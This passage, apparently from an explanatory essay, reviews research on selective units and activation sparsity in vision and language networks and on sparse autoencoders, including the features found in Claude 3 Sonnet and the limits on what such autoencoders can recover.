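In the full paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found no unit for Jennifer Aniston alone, but they found one for *Friends* that fires for her. They also contrast the Spider-Man unit with a face detector in Inception, an older network. The detector responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings, so not every vision network develops units as invariant as the Spider-Man unit.

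These units also affect how CLIP classifies images. One of them responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When the researchers made this unit fire, CLIP classified an image of a dog as a piggy bank.

The theorems would lead us to expect selectivity in these units, because their outputs pass through ReLUs and can't be negative. But CLIP's training directly rewards linking images with words, so a unit that responds to both may reflect the task rather than a pressure for efficiency. Looking only at a unit's strongest responses also makes it seem more selective than it is. A unit whose top images all show spiders could respond weakly to hundreds of other things, and those weak responses might carry information, as the graded responses of macaque face cells may.

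CLIP doesn't have a unit for every concept, either. It can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco unit. The concept also didn't seem to break down into units for simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". The researchers suggest that the network stores it as a direction in its activations or as something more complicated.

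*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw two images and had to say which one strongly activated a given unit. They did better with units from the original networks than with units from scaled-up ones. The experiment therefore gave no sign that larger networks have more selective units, which might be expected because they have more units to spare. This doesn't refute the theory, because a larger network may also learn more concepts and so have no more units per concept than a smaller one.

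### Matching units across networks and brains

If single units recover the true variables behind the data, two systems that learn from similar data should recover the same variables. To test this, Zhou and Klindt measured each unit's interpretability with an automatic score, which is high when the unit responds selectively to one recognisable thing. They also measured the unit's highest absolute correlation with any single unit in a second system. They predicted that more interpretable units would have higher correlations.

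| Systems compared | Inputs | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four vision networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2) | Images | Positive for all 12 ordered pairs |
| Three language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama) | The 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia | Positive but weaker |
| Macaque with 110 recorded neurons, matched to one with 58 | 3,200 images | 0.158 (p = 0.099) |
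| Macaque with 58 recorded neurons, matched to one with 110 | The same images | 0.135 (p = 0.31) |

Neither macaque correlation is statistically significant. If there were no relationship, chance would produce correlations at least this far from zero about 10% and 31% of the time. The samples were also too small to detect a weak relationship reliably. The correlation needed to exceed about 0.19 for the 110 neurons, or 0.26 for the 58, to pass the usual 5% threshold. So the prediction holds for the vision networks and, less clearly, for three small language models that received single words without context, but the recordings don't show that it holds for brains.

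Even the positive results can be explained without appealing to efficiency. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how well units match when two networks represent the same features but mix them differently. The values in the table are for uncorrelated features and mixed units that weight their features equally.

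| Unit in the first network responds to | Closest unit in the second responds to | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Feature 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 | Features 1, 2 and 3 | 0.58 |
| Features 1 and 2 | Features 2 and 3 | 0.5 |

Different mixtures also occur in practice. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks with 8, 16 or 32 units to store 64 features, each active 10% of the time. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights. Yet when the researchers compared how the networks had distributed the features that both stored, almost every unit's best match in the other network was below 0.5.

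A mixed unit is unlikely to have a close match in another network, because there are many ways to mix the same features but only one way to separate them. More interpretable units would then have closer matches even if nothing in training favoured them. Zhou and Klindt's result suggests that selective units reflect something the networks have in common, but it doesn't show that training tends to make units selective.

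### How many hidden units are active

According to the earlier energy equation, the best fraction of active neurons in an ordinary artificial network is one half. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that about half the neurons in transformers were active before training, but only because random weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. Training then made the activity far sparser.

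In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 ReLU units in each hidden layer, about 3% of the units had activity above zero for an average token, or around 90 per layer. The share ranged from 1.1% to 12% across layers. In a vision transformer, 6.3% of the ReLU units were active.

Individual units varied widely in how often they were active. In T5's first layer, a few were active for about half of all tokens, but 93.5% were active for fewer than a tenth. Every unit was active for at least one of the roughly 410,000 tokens in the test. Most hippocampal cells also respond to very little while a few respond to a lot, though the distribution in the hippocampus is far more extreme.

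Larger networks were sparser. In a 32-layer version of T5, fewer than 1% of units were active in many of the middle layers. Wider layers had a smaller percentage of active units but more active units in total.

### Why training makes activity sparse

Li and colleagues tested several explanations for sparse activity by changing the training data. When they gave every image a random label, fewer than 10% of units were active in each layer of the vision transformer, so meaningful labels were not needed for sparsity. Activity also became sparse when they replaced the images with random pixels, and when they kept generating new random images and labels so that the network never saw the same pair twice and could not memorise it.

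They tentatively attribute the sparseness to the training process itself. They proved that the first steps of training reduce activity in a simplified network. To see why, suppose a network must choose between two labels and starts with no preference. One unit adds its activity to the score of one label, but its outgoing weight is still random, so it favours the right label half the time. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right label.

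| Unit's activity | Loss if it favours the right label | Loss if it favours the wrong label | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |

Favouring the wrong label raises the loss by more than favouring the right one lowers it. Until a unit's outgoing weights become useful, the network can therefore reduce its average loss by making the unit less active. This works like the activity penalty that the efficiency theorems require, although the training objective doesn't include one. But the proof covers only the start of training, so it doesn't explain why activity stays low once the weights are useful.

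The experiments with random data also show that sparse activity is weak evidence that a network has learned concepts. The networks in those experiments had no concepts to learn, but their activity was still sparse.

### Current language models

The most common replacement for ReLUs in current language models is SwiGLU, according to *Prox* (2026). Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its input, called the up score and the gate score:

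activity = up score × SiLU(gate score)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU is close to zero when *z* is very negative and close to *z* when *z* is large. With an up score of 2, the unit's activity is 5.7 if the gate score is 3 and −0.28 if the gate score is −3. The activity is therefore small when the gate is nearly closed, but almost never exactly zero. It can also be strongly negative (−5.7 for an up score of −2 and a gate score of 3), so these units don't meet the non-negativity condition behind most of the theorems about selective units.

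Counting units above zero is no longer useful in these models, so researchers have to measure sparseness another way. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the largest fraction of activities they could set to zero while the model kept at least 99% of its accuracy. For each token, they kept the largest activities until these made up a chosen share of the total absolute activity, and set the rest to zero. For example, if six units have activities of 8, −5, 1, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 87% of the total, so a target of 85% sets the other four to zero.

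In tests on three families of open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the hidden units tolerated the most removal, and larger models generally tolerated more than smaller ones. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for ReLUs, but the two measures aren't equivalent, because a unit that the model can do without may still be active.

In the Gemma models, the input to the hidden layer tolerated about as much removal as the gates did, even though it comes from the residual stream, where no activation function pushes values towards zero. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that activity in larger models varied along fewer dimensions relative to its size. Some of the tolerance may therefore come from redundancy, which lets a model lose many small values whether or not its code is sparse.

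### Networks trained to be sparse

Forcing a network's activity to be sparser may not harm it much if sparsity already emerges without any pressure for it. Li and colleagues built transformers that keep only the *k* most active units in each hidden layer and set the others to zero. With a reasonable choice of *k*, these networks performed about as well as ordinary transformers. They were also less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data and to corrupted inputs, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

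Replacing other activation functions with ReLUs before training can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. The vision transformer normally uses a smooth function, and switching to ReLUs lowered its accuracy on 21,000 categories from 47.78% to 47.58%. Converting a language model after training is riskier. Szatkowski and colleagues note that it often requires additional training, which can make the model worse.

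Sparse activity is not the same as selective units, and selectivity seems to require more units. In the toy model, a penalty on activity removed superposition only by making the network drop its less important features. Cirillo and colleagues describe how researchers added layers to a convolutional network, a common type of vision network. Each channel in the new layers responds to one concept, and the researchers trained these channels to take over from the mixed ones. The new network performed about as well as the original. The theory would predict this, because the added layers supply the units needed to represent concepts separately.

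### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores concepts as overlapping directions, researchers can look for those directions without changing the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied an SAE to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They recorded the values of the residual stream halfway through the model and trained the SAE to rewrite each recorded list of numbers as a sum of a few directions.

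For each token, the SAE takes the recorded activity **x** and computes the strength fᵢ of every feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights that detects feature *i* and cᵢ is a constant that sets its threshold. The SAE then reconstructs the activity by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active features and a constant list **b**:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise the average of this loss over many tokens:

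loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, as in the sparse coding algorithm that found edges in natural images. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction serves the same purpose as rescaling the features in that algorithm. The main difference is that an SAE computes all the active features in one step, while in the older method features compete to explain the input.

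Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for a token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Many features were dead, meaning they never fired over ten million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Share dead | Features that fire | 300 active features as a share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 0.03% |
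| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 0.01% |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 0.003% |

All three percentages are far below the hippocampal average of 0.25%, but the comparison means little because researchers choose the size of an SAE, which they can't do for a brain. Every row of the table describes the same layer of the same model, and the code looks ten times sparser in the last row because the SAE is larger.

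### What the features in Claude respond to

One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature, on average, on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on activity evoked by text. Few of the concept cells in the original recordings responded to both pictures and written names.

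Other features are more abstract. One fires on misspelt variables in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. Another responds to functions that add numbers, even if they do so only by calling another function.

To see whether Claude uses these directions, Templeton and colleagues changed the features' strengths and observed the output. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude identified itself as the bridge. When they raised the feature for code errors, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they lowered that feature far below zero, Claude was given faulty code and predicted the output it would have produced without the fault.

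The features usually don't correspond to single units. For each feature in a random sample from the smallest SAE, the team searched all the earlier hidden layers for the unit most correlated with it. For 82% of the features, that correlation was 0.3 or less. Units also seemed to respond to several unrelated things more often than features did. Claude therefore appears to have invariant, sparsely active representations of concepts, but mostly as directions spread across many units, as the theory of superposition predicts for a network with more concepts than units.

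The evidence that features respond specifically to their subjects is stronger than the evidence that they fire every time those subjects come up. When the features the team examined fired strongly, the text was almost always about the right subject, according to ratings by another Claude model. Weak responses were less specific; the bridge feature, for instance, responded weakly to other landmarks in San Francisco. The team found it much harder to test whether a feature fires every time its subject comes up.

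Researchers have since applied SAEs to other kinds of network. Cirillo and colleagues cite work that used them to remove unwanted concepts from image generators and to reduce bias in the generated images. They also note that an SAE is not guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher wants to study.

### What the method imposes

An SAE always describes activity as a sum of a few directions, whether or not the network organises it that way. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out which features such a method can find in the ideal case, where the SAE minimises its loss as well as any encoder could.

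His main condition links the angle between two features' directions to when the features are active. Suppose we shift and scale the second feature's strength so that its average is zero and its lowest value is −1. If θ is the angle between the two directions, the pair can be part of a best solution only if:

−cos θ lies within the range of values that the second feature takes while the first is off

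Two rare, independent features satisfy the condition at any angle, because the second still takes its full range of values while the first is off. But if the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so its only value there is −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two directions must be identical. An ideal SAE therefore can't contain separate features for a general concept and a special case of it, even if the network does.

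The activity penalty causes this. Suppose a network represents any dog with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the dog is a Labrador. The table compares two pairs of features that both reconstruct this activity perfectly.

| Token | Activity | Penalty with "dog" (1, 0) and "labrador" (0, 1) | Penalty with "other dog" (1, 0) and "labrador" (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
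| Labrador | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

The first pair matches how the network works, but the second has the lower penalty because each token activates only one feature. The general feature then stops firing for labradors, which researchers call feature absorption. In real SAEs, a feature for words that start with S may fail to fire for "short". A larger SAE may replace the general feature with one for each special case, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for mathematics can become separate ones for geometry and topology.

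The same reasoning applied earlier to neurons, where a cell for "women other than Jennifer Aniston" used less energy than a cell for all women. Such a narrow cell would be a real property of the brain's code, but an SAE's penalty is part of the tool, so splitting in an SAE is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

Dorrell checked his condition on an SAE that other researchers had trained on one layer of GPT-2 with text from the web. Among 3,700 features, no pair violated it. Violations appeared when he applied the SAE to other layers, and they became more common with distance from the original layer. They also appeared with French and German Wikipedia and with computer code, but not with English Wikipedia. For example, one feature that responded to French loan words in English text fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature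 was.

These failures mean that a feature's label may apply only to text like the text the SAE was trained on. One feature responded to islands and beaches in ordinary text but to nested indentation in code. Researchers who use an SAE to monitor a model on unfamiliar inputs could therefore misread its features, though they can detect the problem with little effort by checking whether the inputs resemble the SAE's training text.

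### Dense variables and the number of features

Some features are not sparse. Dorrell discusses a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that were active for 10% to 50% of tokens. These features came in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative strengths.

The penalty explains this too. If a variable is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a single non-negative feature has to measure it from its lowest value, so the feature's average strength is 1. Two opposite features can measure it from zero, which lowers their combined average to 0.5. Dorrell proved that, when the penalty is small, an ideal SAE uses two features for a single variable that is away from its lowest value more than half the time, and one feature otherwise. Each member of a pair is then active at most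 half the time, as Sun and colleagues observed. Each pair probably reflects a dense variable in the network that the SAE has to force into a sparse form.

The number of features a researcher finds depends on the SAE's size and the strength of its penalty as well as on the network, and making the SAE larger doesn't lead to a final list of concepts. If a token activates two features, a new feature that points straight at that token's activity can replace them with a lower penalty, as happened with the labrador. With enough features, an ideal SAE can therefore use a separate one for each token's activity, unless several tokens lie in the same direction from the constant **b**.

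This is a particular problem for concepts that need more than one dimension. Suppose a network arranged the days of the week in a circle, so that neighbouring days produced similar activity. A large enough SAE would use seven features, one for each day, and the list of features wouldn't show that the days form a cycle. If the network arranged the time of day the same way, there would be no natural point to stop adding features.

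Training may also fail to find the ideal solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features and two SAE units, in which one unit responds to both features and the other is dead. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error, so training can get stuck there. They propose fixing some of the SAE's features to known directions, which improved the recovery of the rest but requires knowing some directions in advance.

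### What comes from the network

SAEs may still find something real despite these results. When splitting hides a hierarchy in the list of features, the hierarchy is still visible in their directions. In the dog example, "other dog" and "labrador" have a cosine of 0.71, while unrelated features would typically have a cosine close to zero. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar directions in Claude had related meanings. For example, the bridge feature was close to features for other places in San Francisco.

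The number of features an SAE uses can also reflect the data. When Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 features on points arranged in a cross, it used only four, one for each arm. An SAE keeps splitting concepts only when the activity varies in more directions.

The steering experiments are harder to interpret. They show that a direction affects Claude's output in the way its label suggests, which an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to do. But this doesn't establish that the network treats the direction as a separate concept, because a "labrador" feature that had absorbed part of "dog" would probably also make a model talk about labradors.

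Comparing networks provides more direct evidence. Longon and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the two networks in each of their toy pairs. When the networks had 16 or 32 units, the SAEs' features matched across the pair much better than the units did. With 32 units, where both networks stored nearly all 64 features, the match approached the maximum. With eight units, the SAEs' features matched less well than the units did, possibly because the two networks had stored different features. The SAEs' features also resembled the true features, which the researchers knew, more than the units did. The researchers found similar improvements in the later layers of vision networks trained on photographs. SAE features from such networks also predicted human brain scans better than the networks' units did.

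A repeat of the comparison used an SAE with random weights in place of one of the trained ones, to check that the improvement didn't come merely from having more numbers that were more often zero. This control tests whether training the SAE matters. Testing whether training the network matters would instead require training an SAE on a network with random weights and checking whether its features look just as meaningful.

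Agreement between two SAEs also can't rule out the distortions Dorrell describes. If both networks represent dogs and labradors the same way, both SAEs will split the concept the same way and their features will match. The toy networks couldn't reveal this problem because their features were independent, which is the case SAEs handle best. Many human concepts are special cases of others, so an SAE's list of features is better evidence that a network distinguishes certain things than that it divides the world into exactly those concepts.
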